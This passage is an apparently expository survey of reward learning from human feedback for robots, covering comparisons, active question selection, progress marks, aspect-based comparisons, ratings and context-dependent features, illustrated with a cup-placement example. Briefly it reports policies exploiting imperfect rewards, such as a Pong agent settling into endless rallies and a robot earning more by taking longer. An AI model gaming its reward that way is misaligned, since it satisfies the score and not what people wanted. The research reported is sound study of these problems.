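Adding a constant to the reward can also change how the robot behaves when the robot controls the length of the task. Suppose the reward model scores each second of movement and people compare clips of equal length. Adding 1 to the score of every second changes no comparison, but it gives a 20-second placement 10 more points than an equally good 10-second one, so the robot can earn more reward by taking longer. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) proves that two rewards differing by a constant can predict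 identical preferences and still have different best policies in tasks of variable length.

The other gap is in the weights of features that never varied within a pair. If the person only ever compares A with B, the edge and laptop features are 0 for both options, so their differences are 0 and their weights stay at their starting values. If both weights start at zero, the robot gives C and D the same score as B. More comparisons of A with B would not help, but one comparison of B with D would. If two features always vary together, say because every cup near the edge was also near the laptop, the answers determine only the sum of their weights.

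A fact about the context, such as "a toddler is in the chair", is true of both placements in a pair or of neither, so its own weight cancels out. It can affect the answer only by changing the weight of something that differs between the placements, such as reach.

### Two papers from 2017

Sadigh and colleagues used comparisons to learn a reward function for simulated driving. Their program generated pairs of manoeuvres and asked a person which was better, choosing each pair to rule out as many candidate reward functions as possible. It learned faster than versions that did not choose their questions or generate their own manoeuvres.

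Christiano and colleagues showed that the approach could train large neural networks. While a policy practised, people compared one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a reward model learned from their answers and supplied the policy's reward. On simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, which have no obvious scoring rule.

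They also found that the comparisons have to continue during training. When they collected them all at the start, a policy playing the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and training on it led the policy into situations that nobody had judged. Collecting comparisons of the policy's latest behaviour lets a person judge those situations.

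Bıyık describes the approach, now better known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, as the standard technique for aligning large pretrained models with human preferences. A developer of such a model can pay for large numbers of comparisons, but someone teaching a robot in their kitchen will put up with perhaps ten, so it matters which ten the robot presents.

### Choosing the next comparison

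A robot may ask for a comparison that is hard to make. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) imagine a robot that knows only that a person's preferred speed lies between 0 and 10 metres per second. To narrow the range efficiently, the robot tries to halve it by asking whether the person would prefer 4.9 or 5.1. These speeds are too close to tell apart, so the answer is nearly random.

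The volume-removal method that Sadigh and colleagues used is vulnerable to this problem. Bıyık and colleagues proved that its objective reaches its best value when the robot shows two identical attempts. In practice, the method worked because the search usually stopped at some other question first.

They proposed choosing the question with the greatest expected *information gain*, which is the amount by which the answer should reduce the robot's uncertainty about the weights. An equivalent way to write it is

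information gain = H(answer) − average over w of H(answer | w).

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. When one of two possible answers has probability p, H is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 if the answers are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will say. The second is the person's own uncertainty about which answer to give, averaged over the weights they might have. A good question is therefore one that the person finds easy to answer but whose answer the robot cannot predict.

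In the cup example, suppose the robot has already learned that reach has weight 1 and the edge has weight −2. It assigns equal probability to a laptop weight of 0, meaning that the person doesn't care, and a laptop weight of −2. The table shows all six possible questions.

| Question | Chance of choosing the first if the laptop weight is 0 | If it is −2 | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
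| A or B | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0 |
| A or C | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0 |
| B or C | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0 |
| B or D | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| C or D | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| A or D | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.16 |

Three of the questions are useless because they don't include D. "A or D" is a slightly better way to ask about the laptop than "B or D", even though B and D differ only with respect to the laptop. Given "A or D", someone who doesn't care about the laptop would usually choose D, which is within reach, and someone who does would usually choose A. Given "B or D", someone who doesn't care has no reason to choose either. If the person answers "A", the robot's belief that they care about the laptop rises from 50% to 73%. Showing B twice would gain nothing, because the person would be exactly as unsure of the answer as the robot.

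Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking questions. The designer sets a minimum information gain for each question, and the robot stops when no question would meet its minimum. With a minimum of 0.2 bits, the robot in the example would ask nothing.

They compared the two methods in driving and object-tossing simulations with 15 people, and on a real robot arm with 12. Everyone answered 15 questions from each method without knowing which was which. People found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks, and in the two simulations they preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions. Bıyık says data efficiency improved about tenfold over the methods of the time.

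An "about equal" option also helped, and simulated users made fewer wrong choices when they had it. In the version of the model the researchers tested, a person would answer "about equal" 46% of the time when comparing C with D and 22% of the time when comparing B with D.

The calculation requires a probability for every possible set of weights, which is manageable for three features but not for a large network. Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and asked about the pairs on which the models disagreed most. They called this a crude approximation, and on some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) instead tracks uncertainty in a small subspace of the network's parameters.

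Other recent work tries to improve the pool of possible questions. If the laptop is always shut away in a drawer, no choice of pairs will reveal its weight in the measure of success. *CRED* (2026) still chooses questions by information gain, but also designs the environments in which the robot asks them, to make the questions more varied and informative.

Information gain can also frustrate people. *Improving through Interaction* (2026) points out that it rewards uncertainty and not quality, so the robot may still show two poor attempts when it has nearly finished learning. The person then sees no progress, even though the robot's estimate is improving. In the table, the best question by this measure offers two placements that the person with the laptop would dislike.

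### Asking about what earlier teaching missed

A robot often starts with some demonstrations before it asks anything. Suppose someone guides its arm to place a cup ten times. The cup always ends up within reach and away from the edges, but its distance from the laptop ranges from 8 to 40 cm. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with reach and edges to think about it. A standard learner gives distance from the laptop a weight near zero, as if the person didn't care about it.

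In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (July 2026), Merker, Walker and Bobu use this variation to find features that the person may have taught poorly. People let a feature vary more when they aren't attending to it. To learn how much variation to expect, they simulate robots that pursue each feature and robots that ignore it. They then work out which set of neglected features best explains the demonstrations. A language model, GPT-5.2, first removes features that a typical person would consider irrelevant to the task.

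The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations. In a study with a real arm carrying a mug, 12 people gave new demonstrations under three conditions: with no guidance, after watching the robot's current behaviour, and after an explanation that named the feature. On a normalised scale, the learned reward improved by 0.021 after the explanation and got worse by 0.018 and 0.016 in the other two conditions.

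Much of that advantage came from how the algorithm weighted the demonstrations. After an explanation, it weighted them on the assumption that the person had attended to the named feature. Without this weighting, the reward got worse in the explanation condition too, by 0.017. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant. The explanations did not reduce workload either, and only five of the 12 people liked them best.

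In October, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. They argue that asking for another demonstration puts the burden back on someone who has already struggled to convey the feature. Their method sorts the features into three groups and uses the groups to build a prior, the robot's belief about the weights before it asks any questions.

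| Group | In the cup example | What the prior assumes about the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | Reach, edge | The estimate from the demonstrations, with its uncertainty |
| Poorly taught | Distance to the laptop | Nothing: the robot discards the estimate and treats all values as equally plausible |
| Irrelevant | Distance to a pen | Close to zero |

The strength of the last assumption depends on the language model's ten votes on each feature. The algorithm multiplies the typical precision (1 divided by the variance) of the well-taught weights by the share of votes for "irrelevant". If the typical precision is 25 and nine of the ten votes on the pen are for "irrelevant", the pen's weight gets a precision of 22.5, or a standard deviation of about 0.21 around zero.

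The robot then chooses questions by information gain. It doesn't need to be told to ask about the laptop, because nearly all its remaining uncertainty is about that. A standard learner would start out fairly confident that the laptop didn't matter and would use its first questions to correct that mistake.

Each question comes with an explanation that the robot is uncertain about one feature, such as the distance to the laptop, and a request that the person focus on that feature when they compare. The algorithm then assumes that they ignored every other feature. In the Bradley–Terry formula, it multiplies each feature's contribution by an attention factor, which is positive for the named feature and zero for the rest.

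This can make an answer less informative. If the person answers the question "A or D" by judging only by the laptop, choosing A shows that they want the cup away from it, but no longer shows that they would give up reach to keep it away. In the example, the information gain falls from 0.16 to 0.13 bits.

Merker and colleagues tested the method in two simulated scenes, in which a robot arm carried either a utensil near a stove or a coffee cup near a laptop. They covered 20 combinations of scene and poorly taught features. After each question, they took the 20 movements that the learned reward ranked highest and scored them with the true reward. The new prior beat standard active learning by 13.0% on average after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. The largest gap, 30.8%, came after four questions in the stove scene, when the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to the person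 and whether the utensil pointed at that person.

Explanations did less well in simulation. When one feature was poorly taught, performance peaked after a few questions and then declined, because the robot kept learning about that feature but not how to balance it against the others. However, a simulated person considers every feature perfectly without prompting, so explanations had little to improve.

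In a test with real people, twelve participants answered ten comparisons in each of two coffee-cup tasks, under all four combinations of prior (old or new) and explanation (with or without). The new prior improved the learned reward (F(1, 11) = 126.68, p < 0.001), and so did the explanation (F(1, 11) = 71.92, p < 0.001). On their own, the two helped about equally, and together they helped more than the sum of their separate effects.

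Explanations also lowered people's reported workload from about 25 to about 17 on a scale from 0 to 100, while the prior made no difference. With explanations, people found the questions easier to answer and their purpose clearer, but did not feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn. Their rankings of the four versions did not differ significantly. One participant was unsure how far to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing the features personally.

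The study shows that comparisons can quickly recover a known goal, which is easier than discovering an unknown one. The researchers told participants the four objectives, showed them three good examples, and measured success against a reward the researchers had written themselves. The robot also always received the correct sorting of features. Learning from someone with unusual views about laptops would be a harder test.

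Some sorting errors are harder to correct than others. If the robot wrongly marks reach as poorly taught, it throws away a good estimate, but its questions can recover what it lost. If it wrongly marks the laptop as irrelevant, it assumes a weight near zero and has little reason to ask about it. When explanations are switched on, the answers cannot correct this mistake at all, because the algorithm assumes that the person was not looking at the laptop.

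## Collecting judgements when whole attempts are hard to compare

The comparisons so far were easy because both placements in a pair involved the same table, person and request. Recordings of longer tasks are rarely so well matched. Suppose that in one recording the robot finds the cup in the kitchen, hurries through the house, bangs the cup on a door frame and sets it down at B. In another, filmed in a different house, it carries the cup steadily without spilling, but is still looking for a free spot when the recording ends. An annotator, a person whose judgements of attempts are used as training data, has no clear answer when asked which is better.

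Annotators who have to answer anyway must decide how to weigh speed against spills, and they won't all weigh them the same way. In *R2S-Eval* (2026), three people independently compared 200 pairs of robot videos in each of two settings. All three agreed on 78.5% of the pairs in one setting and 80.0% in the other. Three people guessing at random would agree a quarter of the time, so the answers carry information. But the annotators disagreed on about one pair in five, even though they had the same list of criteria and both videos in a pair showed the same task.

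Short clips, like those Christiano and colleagues used, are easier to compare than whole attempts. Annotators in *CLARIFY* (2025) compared 1.5-second clips. However, two clips from long attempts may show different stages of the task, such as reaching for a cup and lowering it. A short clip of smooth carrying also looks much the same whether the cup is going to B or to D.

Researchers have tried two other approaches. Some ask when things got better or worse within a single recording. Others still use pairs of whole attempts but ask about one aspect at a time.

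### Marking progress within one recording

*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) is an early demonstration of marking on a large scale. It opens with a request very like the one at the laptop, asking someone "to set a cup down near you." A reward for this would have to account for the many ways to word the request and carry it out, and for the vagueness of "near", while ignoring the colour of the cup.

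The team worked in the Playhouse, a simulated house where one player sets tasks or asks questions and a second player responds. They first trained an agent to imitate people in the second role. People then gave that agent their own instructions in five-minute episodes. In some episodes, another person watched and took over the controls when the agent failed, so the recording showed both the mistake and the correction.

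The team considered asking people to compare open-ended episodes, but episodes with different rooms, tasks and conversations seemed to them too different to compare. They could have asked people to repeat the same interaction from the same starting point, but that is hard to arrange with real robots, and long interactions diverge anyway.

Annotators watched one episode from the agent's viewpoint, moving back and forth through it, and clicked on moments of progress or regress. A positive mark meant that the agent had completed an instruction or come closer to doing so. A negative mark meant that it had made a clear mistake or done something irrelevant. If the instruction was to put an orange duck on the bedroom shelf, the agent could earn positive marks for picking up the duck, entering the bedroom and placing the duck on the shelf. It would earn negative marks for entering the wrong room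 or knocking things over. Asking a relevant question, such as which of two balls the person meant, counted as progress.

Annotators made 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. Most episodes had only one annotator.

### Turning marks into a reward

The team treated a positive mark as a preference for the moments after it over the moments before it. Write U(t) for the score that the reward model gives to the recording up to time t. For two moments in the same recording, with t₁ before t₂, the loss is

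- −log σ(U(t₂) − U(t₁)) if all the marks between them are positive;
- −log σ(U(t₁) − U(t₂)) if all the marks between them are negative;
- C × (U(t₂) − U(t₁))² if there are no marks between them, where C is a constant that controls how strongly the model keeps its score level.

The algorithm skips a pair of moments if both kinds of mark appear between them. The loss is Bradley–Terry, applied to moments instead of attempts. The two moments share a house and a person, so they have the common background that made B and D easy to compare.

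Suppose the robot picks up the cup after 10 seconds (a positive mark), sets it down at D after 25 (negative) and moves it to B after 35 (positive). For the moments at 5, 20, 30 and 40 seconds, the marks imply that 20 is better than both 5 and 30, and that 40 is better than 30. The other three pairs have both positive and negative marks between them, so the marks don't rank them. This recording therefore doesn't show the model whether a cup standing at B is better than a cup in the robot's gripper, but a recording in which the robot went straight to B would.

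The agent's reward at each step is the change in score, U(t + 1) − U(t). If the four moments score 0, 1, 0.2 and 2, the robot gets 1 for picking up the cup, loses 0.8 for putting it at D and gets 1.8 for moving it to B. The total is 2, the final score minus the initial one. Adding a constant to every score would not change these rewards, so the robot could not gain by taking longer, whereas it could when the model scored each second separately. Repeatedly picking up and dropping the cup would bring almost no reward. The total would be slightly above zero because the team discounted each step's reward to 96% of the step before, so a gain outweighs an equal loss a moment later.

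Two details of the training matter for underspecified instructions. For about a third of the episodes, the team created a false example by swapping in an instruction or a reply from another episode, so that the model would learn to penalise behaviour that didn't fit the request. The agent then practised in copies of old episodes, which played back the person's original words and movements. Annotators had rewarded the agent for asking which ball the person meant, but during practice it could not get a useful reply because the person's words were recorded.

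### How the marked agents performed

In live sessions, people gave the agent instructions for five minutes and judged whether it had succeeded. The agent trained on the learned reward succeeded 89% of the time, about 93% of the rate for people in the same role. It succeeded more often than the agent trained only by imitation, and finished sooner. The improvement was larger for moving and handling things than for answering questions.

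The team also ran six scripted tests, such as lifting a named object or putting one object next to another. On the "next to" test, more imitation training no longer helped, but training on the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate. The agent had never received the test's results as rewards.

Other agents did receive them. These agents scored well on the six tests but badly when people judged their behaviour on 162 scenarios, which came from sessions where people had been trying to challenge the agent. This is the trouble with fixed success tests on a larger scale, although some of the failure may come from narrow practice and not from the rules themselves. The scripted agents had practised on six kinds of task with computer-generated wording, and the team suspects that they could not cope with the variety of what people asked.

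The team acknowledged that annotators tend to judge the immediate step. Suppose a plate is standing at B, and the robot has to set the cup down briefly near the edge to free its gripper. If annotators regularly mark that as a mistake, the robot may learn to avoid the only route to a good result. The loss also gives every mark equal weight, so nudging a pen counts as much as nudging the laptop, unless annotators add extra marks.

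As with Pong, a learned score is reliable only for behaviour similar to what people have already judged, so people have to keep judging as the agent improves. The Interactive Agents Team tried this with requests to build a tower. They collected 55,000 episodes from the imitation agent, trained a better agent, and collected another 66,000 from that one. Each round improved the agent, and after the second it outscored people at the task. Few people teaching a robot at home could collect this much data.

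### Cheaper marks, and what they miss

Recent work needs far less marking. In *Event2Reward* (Nie, Fan and colleagues, 2026), annotators mark where progress stalls, goes backwards or recovers, and the model learns from these marks to order moments by progress. For example, if a robot is lifting a cup onto a shelf and the cup slips and falls back onto the table, nobody can say exactly how much progress the robot has kept, but it is clearly less than just before the drop.

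They also tested marks against comparisons. They trained two versions of the same model with the same extra recordings, one on comparisons of whole attempts and the other on relations between moments within an attempt. They used each version as a reward on four simulated tasks. Average success over the course of practice was 36.7% with the relations and 19.4% with the comparisons. A version trained on neither reached 19.6%, so the comparisons added nothing. Four tasks is a small sample, but the result fits the team's reasoning that a verdict on a whole attempt does not show which moments helped.

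In the real-robot experiments, marking the five flawed recordings for each task took about a minute. After half an hour of practice, robots using this reward succeeded 60.0% of the time on three insertion tasks, compared with 37.8% for the best alternative learned reward.

Marks show the direction of a change much better than its size. When Nie and colleagues trained a model only on relations, it ordered the moments well, but its scores within an attempt varied by just 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, which gives a robot little to learn from. They set the scale using clean, successful attempts, counting the halfway point in time as half the progress. They also multiplied the later score by the discount factor before subtracting the earlier one, which removes the small net reward for picking up a cup and dropping it.

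Cao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Grana*, get the scale from subtasks. Annotators mark where each subtask ends and which stretches went badly. If the robot has finished k of K subtasks and is a fraction p of the way through the next, its progress is

(k + p) / K.

A robot assembling a nine-part model aeroplane has a score of 6.5/9 when it is halfway through the seventh part. If it drops the screw it was inserting, its score falls to 6/9, the credit for the first six parts. The formula weights every subtask equally, which is convenient but may not match what the person cares about.

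Twelve annotators tried this scheme and three others on 100 recordings. Marking subtasks and bad stretches took 1.5 minutes per minute of video, and reviewers accepted 90% of the results without changes. Giving numerical progress scores took 2.6 minutes, and reviewers accepted 76%. Marking only the ends of subtasks was quickest, at 1.1 minutes, but missed failures partway through a subtask. Reviewers judged whether annotators had followed the rules, so the acceptance rates do not measure whether two annotators would have marked the same moments.

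Annotators may disagree about where a long attempt went wrong. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators read long records of failed attempts by software agents and picked the step that caused each failure. Two people who read the same record chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of the pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Finding a root cause is harder than noticing a dropped cup, but people marking errors in long tasks will often disagree in the same way.

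Both of the newer schemes tie progress to visible steps in the task, which also causes a problem when the instruction leaves the goal unsaid. Under such rules, lowering a cup gently onto D counts as steady progress to completion. The marks will reflect the person's preference only if the annotators know about it and treat the approach to the laptop as a step backwards.

### Comparing on named aspects

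Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, still have annotators compare attempts side by side, but ask which is better in a particular respect rather than overall. One of their tasks was to move toast from a tray to a plate. In one attempt the robot might pick up the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, and in another it might use the spatula but drop the toast. Annotators struggle to say which attempt is better overall, but they can easily say that the second is more hygienic and the first is better at getting the toast onto the plate.

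For each pair, annotators say which attempt is better on each aspect, or that the two are equal. This avoids the earlier error, where the single answer "A over C" lowered the weight for reach as well as the edge. With named aspects, the person would say that C is better for reach and A for safety from the edge, and each answer would affect only its own aspect.

A single reward model handles all the aspects. It receives a recording and a question such as "What is the score for hygiene?" and returns a number. Write r(y | a) for the score of attempt y on aspect a. The loss for a pair is

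−Σ log σ(r(better attempt | a) − r(worse attempt | a)),

with one term for each aspect, and the better attempt can change from one term to the next. Because the aspect is written in ordinary words, the model can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing.

The researchers keep each attempt's scores separate instead of adding them together. They train the policy to imitate all the recorded attempts, good and bad, with each attempt's scores written into its prompt, so it learns what hygienic attempts and slow attempts look like. At run time, the prompt specifies high scores on the aspects that matter.

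They tested the method on a real robot arm with 20 attempts per task. The table gives success rates in per cent. "Filtered imitation" means copying both the demonstrations and the robot's own successful attempts.

| Method | Set table | Plate toast | Fold shorts | Cube in named bowl | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 68 | 15 | 10 | 33 | 31 |
| Filtered imitation | 65 | 30 | 25 | 29 | 37 |
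| Overall comparisons, same number of pairs | 64 | 0 | 25 | 43 | 33 |
| Overall comparisons, more pairs | 77 | 10 | 30 | 19 | 34 |
| Named aspects | 94 | 70 | 55 | 81 | 75 |

Named aspects beat the next best method by 38 percentage points on average. The fourth row tests whether the method won simply because it collected several answers per pair. Annotators compared enough extra pairs to roughly match the number of answers, except on the shorts task, where this would have cost too much. The extra comparisons made little difference to the results.

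The bowl task favors the method, though. The robot must put a cube into whichever of three bowls the prompt names, and each bowl was one of the aspects. A single overall score can't represent that choice. Without this task, named aspects average 73% and filtered imitation 40%, still a gain of 33 points. In a simulated task of putting two objects away in the right order, named aspects scored 84% and overall comparisons 79%, a difference well within the margin of error.

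Separate scores also let the robot combine qualities it has never seen together. In another simulation, the demonstrations showed a nut going quickly onto the left peg and slowly onto the right one. The policy learned to put the nut quickly onto the right peg, taking about 253 steps, compared with more than 390 when it used overall comparisons.

### What people name, and what it costs

For the toast task, annotators chose for themselves which aspects to compare. They made 1,477 judgements on 295 pairs, using 41 labels. The researchers grouped these labels into six topics, including speed, hygiene and plating quality. A designer writing a fixed test for "put the toast on the plate" might well have left out hygiene.

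For the other three real tasks, the researchers say they set the aspects in advance. So not all of the largest gains in the table depend on people inventing their own aspects. The balance of the answers still changed as the robot improved. With the shorts, annotators first focused on whether each fold happened at all, and later on wrinkles and alignment.

Annotators watched each pair once and answered several questions about it, so an overall comparison took about 1.85 times as long as each answer. Answering all the questions about a pair still takes longer than making one overall comparison. With five answers per pair, as in the toast task, it would take about 2.7 times as long.

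Somebody also has to reduce the labels to a workable list. The toast policy used five aspects, fixed before training. Somebody then has to choose the target scores, and Torne and colleagues list automating that choice as future work. The choice matters because knowing that C is better for reach and A is better for the edge doesn't reveal which the person would rather have. Merker and colleagues' robot had the same problem when it asked about one feature at a time.

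Nor can annotators name what they haven't noticed, although watching two attempts that differ in some respect makes them more likely to notice it.

### Judging one attempt at a time

Annotators can instead watch one attempt at a time and rate it, for example as "bad", "neutral" or "good". Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) point out in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that ratings can show that two attempts are both poor, which a comparison cannot. On the cluttered table, a rating of "bad" for both C and D would suggest that the robot should keep holding the cup. Annotators also watch half as many attempts per answer as they would with comparisons.

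The weakness of ratings is that people use the scale differently. Kharyal and colleagues let eight people choose how many classes to use, and the choices ranged from 4 to 12. Some people put only one attempt in a class. The researchers' method therefore learns only the order of each person's classes, not the distances between them. Participants found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7.

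It is unclear whether rating is easier than comparing. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people were not significantly faster at comparing than at rating, but found comparisons more natural and less ambiguous. Goldberger and Rudi (2026), in *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators*, recommend using both to find the best few items in a large pool. A few thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings quickly separate the good items from the bad, and comparisons then rank the close contenders. Comparing too early wastes effort, because many pairs will contain two weak items.

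People can also watch one attempt and say how it should have been different, as in "move farther from the stove". Hirota, Yang and colleagues (2025) call this comparative language in *Active Reward Learning and Iterative Trajectory Improvement from Comparative Language Feedback*. It resembles a correction, but the robot uses the remark to learn a score, not to change what it is doing. A remark can also convey more information than a choice between two attempts. If each of three features could be higher or lower, there are six possible remarks, and one remark conveys up to 2.6 bits, compared with one bit for a choice between two attempts.

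The robot first has to learn what such remarks refer to. It learns this from pairs of recordings, each with a sentence describing how the second differs from the first. When a person later comments on an attempt, the robot represents an imaginary version with the requested change and treats the remark as a preference for that version. It also assumes people mention what matters most to them. If the cup is at D and the person says "farther from the laptop", the robot infers that this change would help more than moving the cup closer to the hand.

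Ten people used a real arm that had to fetch a spoon hanging above a pan, and answered 20 questions by typing a remark about one attempt and 20 by choosing between two attempts. Typing a remark took 11.3% less time because people had only one attempt to watch. They also rated the experience of giving remarks 23.9% higher on average, but eight of the ten called comparisons convenient, while six said this of remarks.

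The task was small, but preparing for it took 321 recordings and nearly 500 sentences, most of them written by a language model, covering speed, distance from the pan and success with the spoon. The robot can learn only from remarks about objects that appeared in this preparation, and each remark should concern one feature. The method cannot yet work out which feature a natural remark such as "Be careful around that stove" refers to.

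### Choosing what to ask for

| Judgement | When it suits | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall comparison | Short attempts from the same starting point; finding out how a person trades one quality against another | Two attempts to watch for at most one bit; noisy when attempts differ in several ways |
| Marks on one recording | Long tasks, and scenes that nobody can reset | Up to one and a half times the length of the video; short-sighted, and weak on how much each event matters |
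| Named aspects | Complete attempts that are good and bad in different ways | More time per pair, though less per answer; somebody must merge the labels and set the targets |
| Ratings | Sorting a large, mixed collection; finding out whether anything in it is acceptable | One attempt per answer, but each person uses the scale differently |
| Comparative language | A person who is present and has a specific complaint | One attempt per answer, after collecting recordings and sentences about the same objects |

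A person can also combine these kinds of judgement. Someone teaching the robot to bring coffee could begin by rating a batch of recordings and setting aside the hopeless ones. They could then mark where the long attempts went wrong, for example at the door frame, and compare the decent placements on reach, safety from the edge and distance from the laptop. A few overall comparisons are still worth the effort at the end. By asking "A or D?", the robot learns whether this person would get up to fetch the cup to keep coffee away from the keyboard.

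## Making the measure depend on the person and the scene

The person's answer to "A or D?" applies to an adult drinking beside an open laptop. It might be different if the cup had a lid or a toddler were in the chair. A reward model can account for such changes only if its inputs include the facts that cause them. It must also let some facts, such as the toddler's presence, change how much something else matters.

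### Measuring from the person

A model that learns fixed coordinates will perform poorly when the chair moves, much as the fine-tuned π0.5 did on LIBERO-PeRM's unseen layouts. Distances and angles measured from the person's body should carry over better to a new room.

Jiang, Lim and Saxena (2012), in *Learning Object Arrangements in 3D Scenes using Human Context*, measured from people who were not there. Their program filled a room with imaginary bodies in six poses, such as standing, reaching and sitting reclined, and gave each body an activity, such as reading or working. It then scored how well an object at a given spot suited a pose:

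score = distance × angle × orientation × height × activity.

The distance term is measured from a particular joint of the body. The angle term can encode that people want a mouse to their right or left, and the orientation term can encode that a monitor should face them. Because the terms are multiplied together, a television at the perfect distance still scores badly if it faces the wall.

Objects also made some poses more likely than others. A monitor on a desk suggests someone sitting in front of it, and that person's hand suggests a spot for the mouse. Because the model related objects to human poses rather than to each other, it needed only 19 sets of parameters for 19 types of object. Modeling how each type relates to every other would need 171.

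In 20 simulated rooms, the program placed new objects an average of 1.48 metres from where people had put them, compared with 1.71 metres for a method that looked only at other objects. The gap was wider in rooms with furniture but no objects, at 1.65 against 2.33 metres. Errors of this size are larger than the table in the cup example, so the program was finding the right part of a room but not the right spot on a table. On scans of five real rooms, two people rated its arrangements 4.3 out of 5 when it also considered other objects, compared with 3.7 for the best earlier method.

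A robot serving someone at a table can observe a real person instead of imagining one. For the cup, its reward model would need measurements such as these:

| What matters | What the model could receive |
|---|---|
| Reach and posture | Distance from the cup to the hand, and how far the person can stretch from their present position |
| Handedness | Which hand they drink with, and the cup's angle to the left or right of their body |
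| Line of sight | Whether the cup stands between their eyes and the screen |
| Other people | Distance from the cup to each other person's hand, and whether that person is a child |
| Contents | How full and how hot the cup is, and whether it has a lid |

Measuring the right thing can greatly reduce the teaching a model needs. If the reach feature measures from the drinking hand, then for a left-handed person the same weights give B a score of 0 and the spot at (15, 30), on the other side of the laptop, a score of 1. A model that always measured from the right hand would have to learn this person's preferences from scratch.

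### Learning placement rules from examples

Designers don't have to write every spatial rule themselves. *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* introduced PARCC, a formal language for describing how one kind of object should be placed relative to another. A rule can require objects to touch or to lie in a given compass direction from each other. For example, every orange might have to touch another orange to its north or south.

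The learning algorithm searches for rules, up to a set length, that every demonstration satisfies. Many will hold by accident, so it estimates how often randomly placed objects would satisfy each one. It keeps a rule only if there is less than a 5% chance that all the demonstrations would satisfy it by luck. Suppose somebody always puts the cup to the right of the laptop. That area covers 4,000 of the 8,850 square centimetres of free space, or 45%. Three random placements would all land there 9% of the time, and four would 4% of the time, so the algorithm would accept the rule after the fourth demonstration.

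In the study, 35 people looked at eight arrangements of coloured blocks in and around a box. The arrangements followed 12 rules. The participants made eight arrangements of their own with the same patterns, then described the patterns in English and finally in PARCC. The table shows what share of people conveyed each rule.

| Rules | Through demonstrations | In English | In PARCC |
|---|---|---|---|
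| 1–3 | 100% | 94% | 80–86% |
| 4–6 | 100% | 83% | 20% |
| 7–9 | 88–91% | 63% | 6–9% |
| 10–12 | 74–88% | 3% | 0–3% |

Some people may have reproduced a pattern without noticing it. But they generally agreed that a new arrangement matched their demonstrations when the computer generated it from the inferred rules, and disagreed when the computer used the rules they had written.

PARCC handles flat rectangles and has no way to refer to a person. A more basic limitation is that a rule must hold in every demonstration. If somebody extended the language to include reach, and the person put coffee at B on most days but at A when the toddler visited, the algorithm would drop "within reach" because it doesn't hold in some demonstrations. The algorithm could keep a looser rule, "within reach or in the far corner", but the robot still wouldn't know when each option applies.

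### Three ways to bring in the context

One option is to train a separate reward model for each context. Each model can be simple, but what the robot learns about the laptop when the adult is alone doesn't help when the toddler is there. With three features and ten yes-or-no facts about the scene, the robot would have to learn 3,072 weights.

People find it easier to specify a reward one scene at a time. Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan (2018), in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*, asked people to write a separate reward for each environment, then treated each of these rewards as evidence about a single underlying reward. This took 51.4% less time than writing one reward for all the environments at once, and it reduced regret, the reward lost by not behaving in the best way, by 69.8%. The advantage was greatest when each environment contained only some of the relevant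 features. The method assumes that the person wants the same thing everywhere, so it would not by itself explain why the toddler changes the answer.

Another option is a single model that takes the context as an input alongside the features. It can represent any interaction between the two, but has to learn from data which facts about the context matter for which features. *AllotNet* (2026), a model of moral judgements about humanitarian aid, makes this approach easier to inspect by learning several readable sets of weights and using the observed facts to determine how much each set counts.

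The remaining option is to keep the person's preferences fixed and let the context change how much each feature matters. Someone may want to protect their laptop whether the cup is full or empty, but an empty cup poses little threat. If each of the ten facts scaled each of the three features up or down, the model would need three weights and 30 scaling factors, or 33 numbers instead of 3,072.

### Fixed preferences in "Context Matters"

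Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu (2025), in *Context Matters*, developed this last design. For each feature φᵢ they train a small network that takes the feature's value and the full state of the scene, and returns a *calibrated feature* φ′ᵢ. The reward is then an ordinary weighted sum:

s(state) = Σ wᵢ φ′ᵢ(φᵢ(state), state).

The network has to learn which parts of the state count as context, because nobody specifies them. For example, it must learn that the laptop's importance depends on how full the cup is but not on where the stove is.

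In the cup example, the calibrated laptop feature at D might be 1 for a full open cup, 0.5 for a half-full one and 0 for an empty one. The person's laptop weight stays at −2, so D scores −1 with a full cup, 0 with a half-full cup and 1, the same as B, with an empty cup. The same feature could be used for somebody less worried about their laptop, with a weight of −0.5. For them, D scores 0.5 with a full cup, so they would rather have the cup there than get up and fetch it from A.

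To train a calibrated feature, the researchers show people two states and ask in which one the robot better respects "the feature of stove distance given its context". People can also answer that the states are equal. When the stove is off, a gripper right above it and a gripper far away respect the feature equally well, and the network learns from such answers when to ignore distance. The training loss is again Bradley–Terry, applied to one feature at a time. The robot then learns the weights from ordinary comparisons.

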